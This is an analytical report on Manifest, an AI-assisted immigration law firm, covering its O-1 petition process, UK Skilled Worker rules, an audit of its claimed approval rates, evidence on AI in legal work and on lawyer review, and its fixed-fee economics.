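So the engineer's petition should go through at least two lawyers, plus any paralegal who worked on it. The firm has staff for this, including a quality supervisor, Evan J. Law, who has worked in the USCIS office that hears appeals. It has not explained what the second lawyer reads, which matters because these files can be very long. One client, a music technologist from the UK, praised the firm for producing "a thousand page document" on a tight deadline, most of it presumably exhibits. A reviewer could read the petition letter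 in an hour and find it persuasive, but would have to open the exhibits to find one that doesn't support it. Software can help by linking each claim to the page it relies on, but Manifest doesn't list that feature.

ParaLeagle, another company that prepares work visa petitions with software, describes the reviewer's power more bluntly. In its advert for a reviewing attorney, it promises not to file a petition if the attorney is uncomfortable with it. The attorney also signs Form G-28, which identifies the client's representative to the government, on every petition. But in the same advert, the company promises to make the review faster. Manifest's lawyers have similar formal authority. How freely they use it will depend on how many cases each lawyer has, which the firm doesn't publish.

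### Filing and answering the government

Manifest allows four to six weeks for drafting, review and filing. With the earlier steps, the process takes about 7 to 12 weeks from the quiz to the filing. LegalOS advertises applications in as little as 48 hours, so Manifest's schedule looks slow for a firm built on AI. This is probably because other steps now take longer than the writing. The engineer has to find her documents, the experts have to answer emails, and two lawyers have to read the result.

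Once the firm files, the timing depends on USCIS. Under premium processing, the agency will act within 15 business days for an extra government fee. Manifest calls this a guaranteed decision, which slightly overstates it, because the agency can also meet the guarantee by requesting more evidence. For ordinary processing, the firm's O-1 page gives a wait of "2 months+" in one place and 9 to 13 months in another. A start-up would need to know which is right before choosing the engineer's start date.

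Suppose USCIS sends a request for evidence asking how her program has influenced the field. She will usually have up to 12 weeks to reply, and she can reply only once. The software could separate the officer's objections, search the file for material on each, and draft answers, though Manifest hasn't described how it handles this step. The lawyer has to decide whether to find new evidence, explain the old evidence better or rely on other criteria. A language model working from the original letter could easily produce a fluent restatement of the argument that the officer has just found inadequate, which would be the worst response.

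Only the firm's top O-1 plan lists as included replies to these requests and to the more serious notices of intent to deny. If the petition succeeds, the engineer still has to apply for the visa at a US consulate because she is abroad.

### What the client and the employer see

Manifest describes the portal more fully than any other part of the system. The engineer can follow her case, see what her lawyer is working on and send messages. Her employer sees all its foreign workers on one dashboard, with costs and visa expiry dates. Each task in the system has a named owner, a deadline and a next step. Manifest Law contrasts this with firms that describe every unfinished case as "in progress".

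Links to the employer's HR and recruiting software supply much of the data. When the start-up makes an offer, for instance, its HR system could open the engineer's case and fill in her job title and salary. Manifest Law's *Get More from Your Immigration Program at Competitive Pricing* adds that same-day evaluations of candidates appear in the recruiting system. A recruiter may treat a quick evaluation as final, however, and drop a candidate whom a lawyer could have helped. A human "AI-enabled paralegal" connects the systems and sets up the employer's dashboard.

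Some deadline alerts warn the employer that a worker's immigration status is about to expire or that an internal policy date is approaching. These alerts protect the worker directly, provided that the date in the system is correct. Others warn Manifest's quality team that a case may miss a service target, such as a promised response time.

The edit log records the exact changes a lawyer makes to a document, and the employee can read it, which is unusually open for a law firm. The engineer could see from it that her lawyer rewrote a weak paragraph, and the firm could use it to track the mistakes the AI keeps making. The log is less useful for judging a review when the lawyer changed nothing, because the draft may have been excellent or the lawyer may not have read it carefully.

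Manifest also runs sentiment analysis on call transcripts, using software to estimate from people's words whether they are satisfied, worried or annoyed. Its quality team uses the results to find cases that are going badly. The software might flag that the engineer has asked about the same missing letter three times. The results don't show whether her petition is sound, because a cheerful client may have a weak case. Since the firm transcribes at least some conversations between clients and their legal team, clients may reasonably want to know who can read those transcripts and how long the firm keeps them, especially because Manifest OS and the law firm are separate companies.

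### What Manifest has not published

The company has not said which language models it uses, whether it trains its own, or whether clients' documents are used to improve them. It also has not published how often its software misreads a document, invents a fact or puts evidence under the wrong criterion, or how many of those errors the lawyers catch. An approval rate doesn't show this, because it reflects petitions that people have already corrected.

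Manifest appears to test its software, but it has not released any results. The jobs on Built In include building evaluation systems for AI agents, and Manifest OS's *Legal AI Architect* listing is for someone who can help design guardrails and evaluation criteria. The website advertises SOC 2 Type II compliance, which involves an audit of a company's security and data controls over a period of time. That audit does not check whether the legal drafts are correct.

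### A Skilled Worker case in London

Now suppose the engineer takes a job at a software company in London instead of New York. The usual route is the Skilled Worker visa, and the employer has to do much of the work.

The company first needs a sponsor licence from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. To apply, the company sends documents proving it is a genuine business, names the people who will manage sponsorship, and shows that it can keep track of its sponsored workers. Officials may visit the company before they decide. The company can use the same licence for later hires.

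The company then assigns the engineer a certificate of sponsorship, which is an electronic record with a reference number. The record includes her job, salary, hours, start date and an occupation code from an official list. Because she is applying from abroad, the company must ask the Home Office for a certificate for this job. For people already in the UK, the company draws on an annual allocation of certificates. The engineer has three months to use her certificate.

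She needs 70 points. She gets 20 for having a licensed sponsor, 20 for a job at the required skill level and 10 for English. The remaining 20 depend mainly on salary. She can't make up for poor English with higher pay, so the points system works more like a checklist than a score. In July 2025 the government raised the required skill level to degree level, with some exceptions, and in January 2026 it raised the English standard for new applicants to B2, roughly upper intermediate.

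The engineer's salary must meet both the general threshold, which the government set at £41,700 a year in July 2025, and the going rate for her occupation. If that rate were £50,000, an offer of £45,000 would be too low. Recent graduates and some other groups can qualify on less.

The government charges a fee for each stage. The certificate fee rose to £525 in April 2025. In December 2025 the immigration skills charge, a levy on sponsors, rose to £1,320 a year for medium and large employers, or £3,960 for a three-year visa. The employer must pay both itself. The engineer owes a visa application fee and a health surcharge, set at £1,035 a year in February 2024, though many employers pay these for their staff. Ministers often change fees and thresholds, so some of these amounts may have risen since then.

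The engineer's own application is short. She enters the certificate's reference number and proves her identity and her English. She also shows some savings, unless the company agrees to support her at first. The Home Office usually decides applications from abroad within about three weeks.

The company's duties continue for as long as it sponsors her. It must keep records of her pay, absences, contact details and right to work. It has ten working days to report certain events, including a failure to start work, a resignation, an unauthorised absence of more than ten working days, a pay cut or a significant change in her job. If it neglects these duties, the Home Office can suspend or revoke its licence. Revocation would put at risk the permission of the engineer and every other worker the company sponsors.

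### Which steps carry over

| Step | O-1 in the US | Skilled Worker in the UK | Could Manifest reuse its software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility check | Is her record extraordinary? | Do the job, pay and English meet the rules? | The quiz format, but not the legal test |
| Documents | Hundreds of pages about her career | A short set about her, and more about the employer | Yes, with new checklists |
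| Matching | Evidence to eight criteria | Job to an occupation code, salary to a threshold | Mostly not |
| Petition letter | The centre of the case | None in an ordinary case | Rarely |
| Forms | Form I-129 | Certificate of sponsorship and visa application | In part, with new forms and data |
| Human review | Is the argument persuasive and true? | Are the code, pay and dates right? | Yes, with UK-trained reviewers |
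| Government questions | A formal request for evidence | Officials may ask for more, often about the job or employer | In part |
| After approval | Track the expiry date and changes to the job | Report changes and keep records | Yes, with many more alerts |

The portal, HR links and alerts would be useful in London almost immediately, but the drafting system, which probably took the most legal expertise to build, would be needed much less.

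This is a difference between visa categories as much as between countries. The UK's Global Talent visa is closer to the O-1, because many applicants must submit letters and evidence to persuade an expert body to endorse their achievements. An American H-1B case depends more on the job, the worker's degree and the wage. Manifest takes H-1B cases, so its software must already handle some fixed rules. A London office could also use the drafting tools for founders and researchers, but an employer that wants 20 ordinary work permits will mostly need Skilled Worker visas.

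### What fixed rules mean for the software

A language model predicts plausible text, which is useful when several arguments could be right. An ordinary program is safer for checking whether £45,000 is less than £50,000, because it gives the same answer every time and can show which rule it applied.

LawFairy, a British firm, already works this way. Rose (2026) reported in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* that its staff have written software decision pathways for more than 70 UK immigration and nationality routes. The firm uses generative AI in the interface but not to reach legal conclusions. Its first successful client was a Swiss man whose previous adviser had prepared an application in the wrong visa category. LawFairy identified the right category and referred him to a solicitor, who found further problems and saw the corrected application through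 to approval in September 2026.

That is a single case, reported by LawFairy, but it suggests a sensible division of labour for Manifest in the UK. A language model could read the engineer's contract and extract her salary and hours. Coded rules would then compare them with the current threshold and going rate, and a person would deal with anything doubtful. Someone would also need to update the rules quickly when the figures change, because a tool with last year's table would repeat the same error across cases. The general threshold rose from £26,200 to £38,700 in April 2024, and rose again 15 months later.

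The UK case does leave some room for judgement, particularly over the occupation code. The engineer might spend half her time writing software and half managing a team, and the two jobs may have different going rates. The Home Office can also refuse an application if it doubts that the job is genuine. A drafting tool could do real damage here, because it will probably write a good job description for whatever code it is given, whether or not the engineer does that work. The reviewer in London should therefore compare the description with what her manager expects her to do, which none of the documents record.

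### Predicting next year's permits

King told Rose that immigration lawyers "don't want to fill in forms" and would rather be partners to their clients. She gave the example of warning a client that it will need 20 permits next year. Manifest already advertises forecasts built from past trends, hiring plans, expected growth and upcoming sponsorship needs, but it hasn't published how accurate they have been.

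In such a forecast, renewals are easier to predict than new cases. Suppose a London company has 12 sponsored workers whose visas expire next year and who all want to stay. It also plans to hire 32 engineers, and in the past a quarter of its new engineers have needed sponsorship. That makes 12 renewals and about 8 new cases, or about 20 in total. The software can count the renewals from its own records, and that number holds as long as nobody leaves. The number of new cases is much less certain, because it depends on the hiring plan and on who applies. If the company hires half as many engineers, the total falls to about 16.

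A UK employer can use the forecast to budget for fees and request a large enough allocation of certificates for the workers who are already in the country. It can also compare salaries with the threshold before renewals are due, and find out in time whether anyone needs a pay rise to qualify. This would be particularly useful after a rule change, when an adviser with access to the HR data could give every client a list of the affected workers within a day or so.

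In the US, the same forecast would be less useful for some visas. An employer may know that it will need eight H-1Bs, but the lottery determines how many it gets. O-1 cases are even harder to predict from a hiring plan, because each depends on the achievements of a particular person, whom the employer may not have met yet. King's idea therefore suits the UK better than Manifest's drafting software does, but it depends on employers being willing to share their hiring plans and payroll data with a newly arrived firm.

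## What the evidence shows about quality and mistakes

When Manifest OS announced its funding in April 2026, it said that Manifest Law's visa approval rate was 15% higher than the national average, that the firm replied to clients three times faster than traditional firms, and that it accepted fewer than 1% of the lawyers who applied. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked these figures. Only the approval rate has an obvious public benchmark, which is the statistics from USCIS, the agency that decides the petitions.

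### The 15% claim against the official figures

According to the company's footnote, the claim compares Manifest's cases decided in "Q3 2025" with the rates USCIS published for EB-1 and O-1 petitions in the same period. EB-1 covers three green card categories: EB-1A for people with sustained acclaim, EB-1B for outstanding professors and researchers, and EB-1C for executives and managers of multinational companies. In the footnote, the company does not explain whether "15%" is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points, or how it combined the categories.

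The quarter is ambiguous too. The US government's financial year begins in October, so its third quarter of 2025 ran from April to June, as Esterline (2025) notes in *Legal Immigration in Numbers*. Manifest Law probably meant those months, because its news articles use the government's quarters. But the newest figures available when the company made its claim were for July to September, which USCIS had released on 20 March, according to Malik's *USCIS Denial Rates and Processing Times in FY 2025*.

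*USCIS Q3 Data*, an article by Davidson on Manifest Law's website, gives national approval rates for April to June 2025 of 93.8% for the O-1, 66.6% for the EB-1A and 79.7% for all EB-1 petitions. Manifest, the firm making the claim, copied these numbers from the government, but they are probably accurate. Malik, who manages a competing law firm, lists the same full-year approvals and denials for the O-1 and EB-1A as Manifest does.

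The table shows the approval rate Manifest would have needed, depending on what it compared itself with.

| National benchmark, April to June 2025 | Rate | Manifest's rate if 15% higher | Manifest's rate if 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-1 | 93.8% | 107.9% | 108.8% |
| All EB-1 | 79.7% | 91.7% | 94.7% |
| EB-1A | 66.6% | 76.6% | 81.6% |
| Simple average of O-1 and all EB-1 | 86.8% | 99.8% | 101.8% |
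| Simple average of O-1 and EB-1A | 80.2% | 92.2% | 95.2% |

The claim can't be true of O-1 petitions alone, because a firm that won every one would have beaten the national rate by only 6.2 percentage points, or 6.6% in relative terms. Any larger advantage has to come from the EB-1 cases or from how the company averaged the two.

The last row seems the most plausible. It puts Manifest's approval rate at a believable 92% to 95%, on the assumption that the firm wrote "EB-1" but meant the EB-1A, the EB-1 category it markets most to individual clients. The claim is easier to meet if the quarter was July to September instead. *USCIS Releases Third Quarter Approval Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (Espinoza Jaen, 2026) gives approval rates of 92.7% for the O-1 and 53.4% for the EB-1A in those months. Their simple average is about 73%, so Manifest would have needed 84% or 88%.

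The headline figure is of little use to the Brazilian engineer considering an O-1A, because about 94 in 100 O-1 petitions succeeded anyway. That government figure also includes O-2 petitions for support staff, as DeBara notes in *O‑1 Visa Approval Rate*, so the rate for O-1 petitions alone could be slightly different.

The figure matters more to someone considering an EB-1A, but for them it is now out of date. The national EB-1A approval rate fell to 32.2% in April to June 2026, the lowest quarterly rate on record. Even if Manifest still did 15% better, most of its EB-1A clients would be refused, with a success rate of 37%, or 47% if the claim means percentage points.

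### How average work could produce the same gap

The mix of cases could explain much of the difference. Suppose Manifest matched the national approval rate in each category between July and September 2025, and had four O-1 decisions for every EB-1A decision. Its overall approval rate would be about 85%, which is 16% higher than the simple average of the two national rates. With the April to June figures, the same mix would put it 10% higher. Case mix wouldn't explain the difference if Manifest weighted the national rates to match its own cases, but it hasn't published its method.

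A firm's EB-1 approval rate also depends on which types of EB-1 petition it files. In the 2025 financial year, USCIS approved 97.1% of EB-1C petitions, which are for multinational executives and managers, and 81.2% of all EB-1 petitions, according to Espinoza Jaen's *EB‑1A Approval Rate in 2025 and 2026*. A firm that only transferred executives for large companies would have beaten the overall EB-1 rate by about 16 percentage points with an average EB-1C approval rate.

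Manifest also chooses its clients. It screens people with an intake quiz before they can hire the firm, and its consultation attorneys turn away those who don't fit. This selection could raise its approval rate without any improvement in the petitions themselves. Suppose 100 people want an EB-1A. Sixty have strong records and a 90% chance of approval, and the other 40 have weak records and a 30% chance. If everyone files, USCIS approves 66. If a firm turns away half of the weak candidates, it files 80 petitions and wins 60, for an approval rate of 75% instead of 66%.

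Turning people away can be good advice and may save them thousands of dollars, but it isn't evidence that the software or the lawyers make a given case stronger. The national EB-1A figure is especially easy to beat because people can file these petitions themselves. Ana Gabriela Urizar, a former Manifest attorney, told Espinoza Jaen that the pool therefore "includes petitions at every level of strength". Any competent firm that screens its clients should do better than that pool.

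Chance is another possible explanation. Manifest has not said how many decisions it received in the quarter. If there were 100, chance alone could move an approval rate of around 80% by eight points in either direction.

### The other approval rates Manifest advertises

Different pages on Manifest Law's website also give a "historical approval rate" of 94%, 96% and 97%, and an event page advertises a rate 7% higher than the USCIS average. The pages may have been written at different times, which would explain some of the variation, but a client who saw two of them would not know which figure to believe.

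Manifest Law's historical approval rates include cases its lawyers handled at previous firms, according to the small print on its page about its lawyers. On the same page, the firm advertises more than 250,000 cases filed by its lawyers, also counting previous firms, while Manifest OS reported about 3,000 client engagements in April. If the approval rate covers the same cases, only about 1% of them were Manifest's, so the rate would measure the lawyers' careers and provide almost no evidence about the software.

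Manifest Law understates the US average approval rate for the O-1 in recent years. It compares its co-counsel's 95% approval rate with a national average of 85%, but DeBara's table, on the firm's own website, shows a national rate of at least 89.7% in every financial year since 2020, and 93.9% in 2025. Compared with the 2025 rate, the co-counsel's advantage is about one percentage point rather than ten.

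### What would settle it

Manifest could answer most of these doubts by publishing a table of the petitions it filed in each visa category and quarter, showing how many USCIS approved, denied or had yet to decide, and how many the firm withdrew. It should also explain whether a petition that USCIS denies, then approves after a free re-file, counts as one denial and one approval or just one approval.

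Requests for evidence would be a useful additional measure of quality for the O-1, since they are far more common than denials. By the third quarter of the 2025 financial year, 18.7% of that year's O-1 cases had received one, according to Davidson, while about 6% were denied over the full year. A firm that prepares petitions unusually well should get fewer requests, and that difference would show up in a smaller sample than a difference in denials would.

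None of this would fully separate the quality of a firm's work from the strength of its clients' achievements. To do so, Manifest and a few other firms could give former USCIS officers a sample of their petitions with the firms' names removed. The officers would rate the client's achievements first and then the petition. This would be expensive, but a firm that employs several former officials could arrange it more easily than most.

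### Response times and the selection of lawyers

The claim about response times has even less support. Its footnote in the April release contains only the standard warning that prior results do not guarantee a similar outcome. The company does not name the traditional firms, describe how it measured their response times or give either response time in hours.

On its page for larger employers, Manifest Law promises a "response in minutes, not days". This doesn't fit well with the claim that it is three times faster than a traditional firm. If a traditional firm takes an eight-hour working day to reply, a firm three times faster takes 2 hours and 40 minutes. The two claims might describe different kinds of message, or "minutes, not days" might just be a slogan.

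Manifest may well still reply faster. Its client portal presumably records when each message and reply is sent, so the firm probably has the data for its own side of the comparison. It would need to exclude automatic acknowledgements and measure the time until the client's question was answered, because a paralegal's quick "I'll check with your attorney" is a reply but doesn't yet help the client much.

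The company's claimed acceptance rate accounts for only about half of the lawyers it says it has. Legal Futures reported that more than 100 had joined out of 5,000 who applied, which would be 2%. The most likely explanation is that the total includes co-counsel who never applied, since Manifest Law names only 12 attorneys on its main page about the firm. The company's two figures may instead come from different dates, or one may be a count of offers and the other a count of people.

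A low acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality because it depends as much on who applies as on who is accepted, and an online job advert can attract hundreds of people with no immigration experience. The lawyers' records are more informative. Several lawyers on the page have, by their own count, filed more than 1,000 cases.

### Experiments on legal work with AI

Better evidence on the general idea comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers give some people an AI tool and compare them with people who work without it. None of the experiments below involved visa petitions, and most participants were students. These experiments can show what is plausible for a firm like Manifest, but not how well its own software works.

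The most relevant recent study is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim, in this case a claim for debt. Before a Californian court grants one, its staff must check that the creditor's documents meet a list of legal requirements. The researchers built an AI assistant that reads the file, gives a recommendation on each requirement and highlights the passage it relied on. They tested it with 66 law students.

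Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest where students had to search many documents, and there they made up to 62% fewer errors. Worledge and colleagues think theirs may be the first study of people working with AI on a legal task to find a meaningful improvement in both speed and accuracy.

Earlier experiments mostly found that AI saved time. Worledge and colleagues describe one from 2024 by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, in which 59 law students completed drafting assignments. Those with GPT-4 were much faster, but the quality of their work changed little. In another, Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints to read. AI highlighting cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

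The choice of tool also matters. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises an experiment by Schwarcz and colleagues that compared two tools on six realistic legal tasks. Vincent AI, a legal research product, mainly made people faster. OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model that reasons before answering, improved the quality of their work more, especially the depth of analysis. Results also depended on whether people engaged with the AI's suggestions or passively accepted them.

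The older results support Manifest's claim that AI saves lawyers time. They probably understate how well AI can now draft, because current models are much stronger than GPT-4 or o1-preview. It is less certain that AI improves quality. The evidence for that is strongest for work like the default judgment task, where a person checks documents against fixed requirements with the relevant passages in view. Such work is more like preparing a British Skilled Worker application than arguing that an engineer's program is of major significance.

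### Invented citations in British courts

Language models sometimes invent court cases or quotations that look real, an error commonly called a hallucination, and these reach the courts when checking fails. Matthew Lee, a barrister, keeps a collection of confirmed and suspected UK examples. It had 76 cases at the start of September 2026, when he published *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, and 100 by the end of October. He knew of only two or three when he began writing about the subject in February 2025, and he had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now.

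Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% of the entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or their teams. The rest are mixed or unclear. About 37% come from the First-tier and Upper Tribunals, which hear immigration appeals and many other disputes. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more mistakes, because nobody knows how many documents each group files using AI. The rapid growth in recorded cases may be partly due to judges getting better at spotting false citations.

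Two people at Sarker Solicitors, a firm in East London, used AI to generate the grounds of appeal and the skeleton argument (a written outline of the client's case) in a recent immigration appeal, according to *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns* (Rose, 2026). They reported themselves to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. The judge blamed the solicitors' misuse of AI more than the AI itself. A self-report starts a regulatory process, but the article does not give its outcome.

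Large firms have the same problem. Pinsent Masons, an international firm, referred itself to the SRA in May 2026 over AI hallucinations in a court case, and the referral included three of its solicitors, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026). A firm of that size has plenty of experienced people who could have checked the citations, so employing them is not enough to prevent these mistakes.

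The most severe penalty was for a registered foreign lawyer (someone who qualified abroad and is registered to practise with solicitors in England and Wales). The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck him off after he used misleading AI-generated quotations and citations while defending himself before it (Rose, 2026, *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*). He was already facing a disciplinary case, so his penalty is a poor guide to how a solicitor with a clean record would be punished for missing one false citation.

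By August 2026, the SRA was investigating other possible misuse of AI, and it has raised concerns about supervision and confidentiality as well as citations (Dino, 2026, *UK Solicitors Regulation Authority investigates potential AI misuse by solicitors*). The Law Society, which represents solicitors, says they remain accountable when they use AI (Law360, *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*). Manifest's London advisers may come under a different regulator, but their clients would expect at least the same accountability.

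Few ordinary work visa applications cite court cases, so this mistake should be rare in Manifest's UK work. Other AI errors may be harder to detect in these applications than in an appeal, where a judge and an opposing lawyer can look up every case. No opposing lawyer checks a visa application, and if an official refuses it because of a false statement, the client may never find out that software wrote the statement.

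The Upper Tribunal has also warned about forged evidence. Rose reported that the tribunal had dismissed five appeals involving the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives residence rights to European citizens and some of their relatives. In the wider group of ten appeals, the judges had seen bank statements, residence cards and birth certificates that looked authentic but were not. Most of the appellants had no lawyer. The tribunal stressed that using AI is not in itself a sign of fraud. But the warning matters to a firm that uses software to read clients' documents, because a program can accurately copy the balance from a bank statement without checking whether the statement is real.

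### How much a reviewing lawyer catches

Manifest's answer to all of these risks is that lawyers review everything. How well this works depends a lot on how much time they have. Worledge and colleagues found that attorneys at the Los Angeles court spent an average of four minutes on each default judgment, checking more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough that it should have refused, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that needed correcting before judgment.

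The research assistants who did the audit took about 14 minutes per case, and the files averaged 55 pages. At that pace, a thousand-page O-1 petition would take more than four hours. Much of the petition is probably repetitive, so a skilled reviewer could go faster, but a careful check would still take a good part of a working day. A firm that charges fixed fees has a financial reason to spend less time on the check.

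Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without much thought, makes the problem worse. Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which AI explanations led people to rely more on wrong answers. Showing the reviewer the exact passage behind each statement seems to work better than an explanation, because the reviewer can check the statement in seconds.

Even this doesn't help much with omissions. If the software leaves out the engineer's best piece of evidence, every sentence in the draft may be true and every reference correct. The reviewer will notice the gap only if they know her file or ask her what is missing. Invented court cases are among the easiest errors to catch, since a quick search exposes them, yet lawyers have filed them.

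A second reviewer helps most when working independently of the first. Suppose each of two lawyers misses 30% of the errors in a draft. If the second starts afresh and is no more likely to miss the errors the first missed than any others, only 9% get through. If the second mostly trusts the first, the figure will be closer to 30%. Manifest promises a second review, but whether clients benefit depends on how the firm organises it.

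Manifest could fairly easily measure how well its lawyers catch mistakes by planting known errors in practice petitions, such as a wrong date, an exaggerated claim or a missing exhibit, and counting how many they find. Its edit log already records what they change in real petitions. A published catch rate of even 80% would be more reassuring than another approval rate, because it would measure lawyer review, the safeguard the firm's whole model depends on.

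### Who loses when a visa is refused

Manifest takes on some of the cost of a denial. Under Manifest Law's *No Win, No Fee*, a client who is denied an O-1 or another eligible visa can get a free re-file, a partial refund of the legal fee, or both. On the two most expensive plans, the firm re-files first and pays a refund only if the second petition also fails. Gold plan clients choose either a re-file or a refund. The client doesn't have to prove that the firm made a mistake, which is an advantage over suing for negligence.

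The guarantee is narrower than the "100% refund available" on some of the firm's other pages. Each client's engagement letter sets the refund percentage, and government filing fees are never refundable. The client must request the refund within 30 days. Anyone who has ever been arrested does not qualify, even if the arrest is no longer on record. A client who loses confidence in the firm and changes lawyers when USCIS asks for more evidence gives up the guarantee.

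The guarantee doesn't cover most of the harm from a denial. If the engineer's petition fails, she may lose the job and have to disclose the denial when she applies for another visa. The start-up loses months and has to either pay the filing fee again or find someone else. For Manifest, a free re-file takes some staff time. The parties' interests overlap, but the engineer has much more at stake than the firm does.

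It should at least be easier to tell who was at fault in London. Two good lawyers may disagree about why a US officer found an O-1 petition unpersuasive, but they would have much less to disagree about if a UK Skilled Worker application failed because the adviser chose the wrong occupation code or used last year's salary threshold.

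## Fixed fees and where the profit comes from

When software shortens a case, a lawyer who bills by the hour earns less from it. If a petition takes 20 hours at $300 an hour, the client pays $6,000. If software cuts the work to 10 hours, the bill falls to $3,000. Under a fixed fee agreed for each case, the client would still pay $6,000 and the firm would keep whatever it saved. Much of Mishin's argument for Manifest depends on this difference.

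An hourly firm with plenty of work can sell the ten spare hours to someone else, and may raise its rates if its lawyers now get more done in an hour. It loses money only if it can't find the extra clients. A fixed-fee firm bears the cost when a case turns out harder than expected. According to Nolo's consumer guide *Is It Better to Pay My Immigration Attorney a Flat Fee*, lawyers estimate the time a case will take from similar past cases, and often include a clause that lets them charge extra for surprises, such as a criminal record the client forgot to mention.

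### Most immigration lawyers already charged fixed fees

Immigration lawyers had mostly abandoned hourly billing before Manifest OS existed, although Mishin says his company's mission is to "end the billable hour". A survey by the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA, 2022) on the economics of the field received more than 1,700 responses, and 87% of respondents worked mainly for fixed fees. The share was similar in business immigration. The average respondent spent 30 hours a week on fixed-fee work and 5 on hourly work, down from 14 in 2019.

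Hourly billers seem to bring in more money. AILA's *Hourly vs. Flat Fee Billing in an Era of Uncertainty and Change* (2025), a seminar for lawyers thinking of switching, put the difference at 19% of revenue. Hourly billing may not be the cause, since hourly billers may work at larger firms, which charge more.

The billable hour is far more common in other legal fields. Manifest OS says it accounts for 90% of the roughly $400 billion that Americans spend on legal services. Best Law Firms' *Law Firms Embrace AFAs, But Clients Want More Flexibility* reports that 96% of firms with at least 150 lawyers said they offered alternatives. But firms that offer fixed fees may not use them for most of their work, and Bloomberg Law's *Tech Startup Nexl Raises $23 Million, Aims for Top 50 Law Firms* described little sign of widespread change in how firms bill.

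Manifest's claim therefore fits the unnamed second area of law it plans to enter better than it fits immigration, where its rivals have had the same reason to save time for years. The fixed fee alone gives Manifest no advantage over them, so if it is more profitable, it must have lower costs, more cases or higher prices.

### One visa case before and after automation

The example below uses invented costs for one O-1 petition at a fee of $8,500. A lawyer costs the firm $120 an hour and support staff cost $40. Automation cuts the lawyer's time from 20 hours to 10 and support time from 25 hours to 10, while software costs rise. Marketing, office and general administration costs stay the same.

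| | Before automation | After automation | After, with a request for evidence | After, with a lower fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | $8,500 | $8,500 | $8,500 | $6,000 |
| Lawyer time | $2,400 | $1,200 | $2,160 | $1,200 |
| Support staff | $1,000 | $400 | $640 | $400 |
| Software | $100 | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| Marketing, office and administration | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Profit | $2,500 | $3,800 | $2,600 | $1,300 |

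Automation raises the profit by $1,300, or about half. The gain depends heavily on how much time the software saves. In the default judgment experiment by Worledge and colleagues, the AI assistant made people about 26% faster. If all the staff time in this example fell by 26%, the profit would rise by less than $400. The software probably saves more time than that on form filling and less on strategy.

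After automation, the largest cost is marketing, office and administration, which better drafting doesn't reduce. This helps explain why Manifest OS runs one central back office for every lawyer under the brand. Cutting these overheads by a fifth would save $500 a case.

Manifest OS says lawyers in small practices spend up to two-thirds of their time on non-legal work. AILA found a much lower share, 23%, based on 8 hours of office administration and 4 hours of marketing in a week of about 52 hours. The gap may be partly due to different definitions, because AILA presumably counts filling in forms as client work.

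### When the government asks for more evidence

In the third column, USCIS asks for more evidence, and the reply takes 8 hours of a lawyer's time and 6 of support. That costs $1,200 and almost wipes out the gain from automation.

A firm with many cases can plan for this. Espinoza Jaen's *How Many O‑1 Visas Are Issued Per Year?* reports requests in 24.2% of the O petitions that USCIS completed between October 2025 and June 2026. At that rate, replies would cost the firm about $290 per case on average. A request also signals a higher risk of losing, since USCIS approved two-thirds of the petitions that drew one and, by subtraction, almost 99% of those that didn't.

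A change in government policy is harder to plan for, because it affects every case at once. The denial rate for O petitions rose from 5.5% in the 2024 financial year to 8.9% in the first half of 2026, according to SMA Immigration, a law firm. Since August 2026, officers have been freer to deny a weak application without first asking for evidence, according to the University of Washington's *USCIS Revises Policy on RFEs and NOIDs* (2026). A firm might then write fewer replies to evidence requests but pay for more refunds and repeat filings. AILA warned that shifting policies can make fixed fees "woefully inadequate".

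### When competitors cut their prices

Rivals can buy or build similar software, so Manifest may not keep the savings for long. If the fee fell to $7,200, the firm in the example would make $2,500, the same as before automation, and the client would get most of the benefit. At $6,000, the firm would make $1,300.

The firm could still do well by handling more cases. A lawyer working 1,600 hours a year could complete 80 petitions before automation and 160 after it. At the old fee, 80 petitions produce a profit of about $200,000. At a fee of $6,000, 160 petitions produce $208,000. The firm therefore has to find twice as many clients to make about the same profit, without spending more on marketing per client.

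Manifest already has close competitors. *Manifest Law Alternatives*, a sales page from Beyond Border, lists that firm's O-1 fee as $8,000 to $10,000, including replies to requests for evidence, and the fee at Alma, another competitor, as a flat $8,000. Because it is a sales page, it is more reliable on Beyond Border's own prices than on its rivals' faults.

### What Manifest charges

Manifest Law listed four O-1 prices in May 2026, excluding government fees.

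| Plan | Legal fee | Refund after a denial | Replies to requests for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | $6,999 | None | Extra |
| Gold | $8,500 | 60% | Extra |
| Platinum | $10,500 | 100%, after a second denial | Extra |
| Diamond | $12,500 | 100%, after a second denial | Included |

These prices are within the normal range. Davidson's *O-1 Visa Costs Explained* puts most flat fees at $5,000 to $15,000. According to Manifest's own comparison, Ellis, a New York competitor, charges $12,000, which covers all replies, and gives a full refund if the visa is not approved. That is $500 less than Diamond, although Diamond adds a review by a former USCIS officer.

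Manifest's website is unclear about what a Silver client would pay for a reply. The firm sells replies as an add-on to the three cheaper plans, but Davidson writes there that it answers simple requests from existing clients for free. Law firms may charge $2,000 to $4,000 for longer replies. A client has reason to get the terms in writing, because a Silver case with a $4,000 reply would cost nearly $11,000.

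Employers get less information about prices. Manifest Law promises larger companies a price per case with "no extra charges, period", including advice and access to the portal, but publishes no amounts. An HR manager who can call a lawyer without being billed for the time may raise problems earlier. The firm has to cover the cost of those calls from its case fees.

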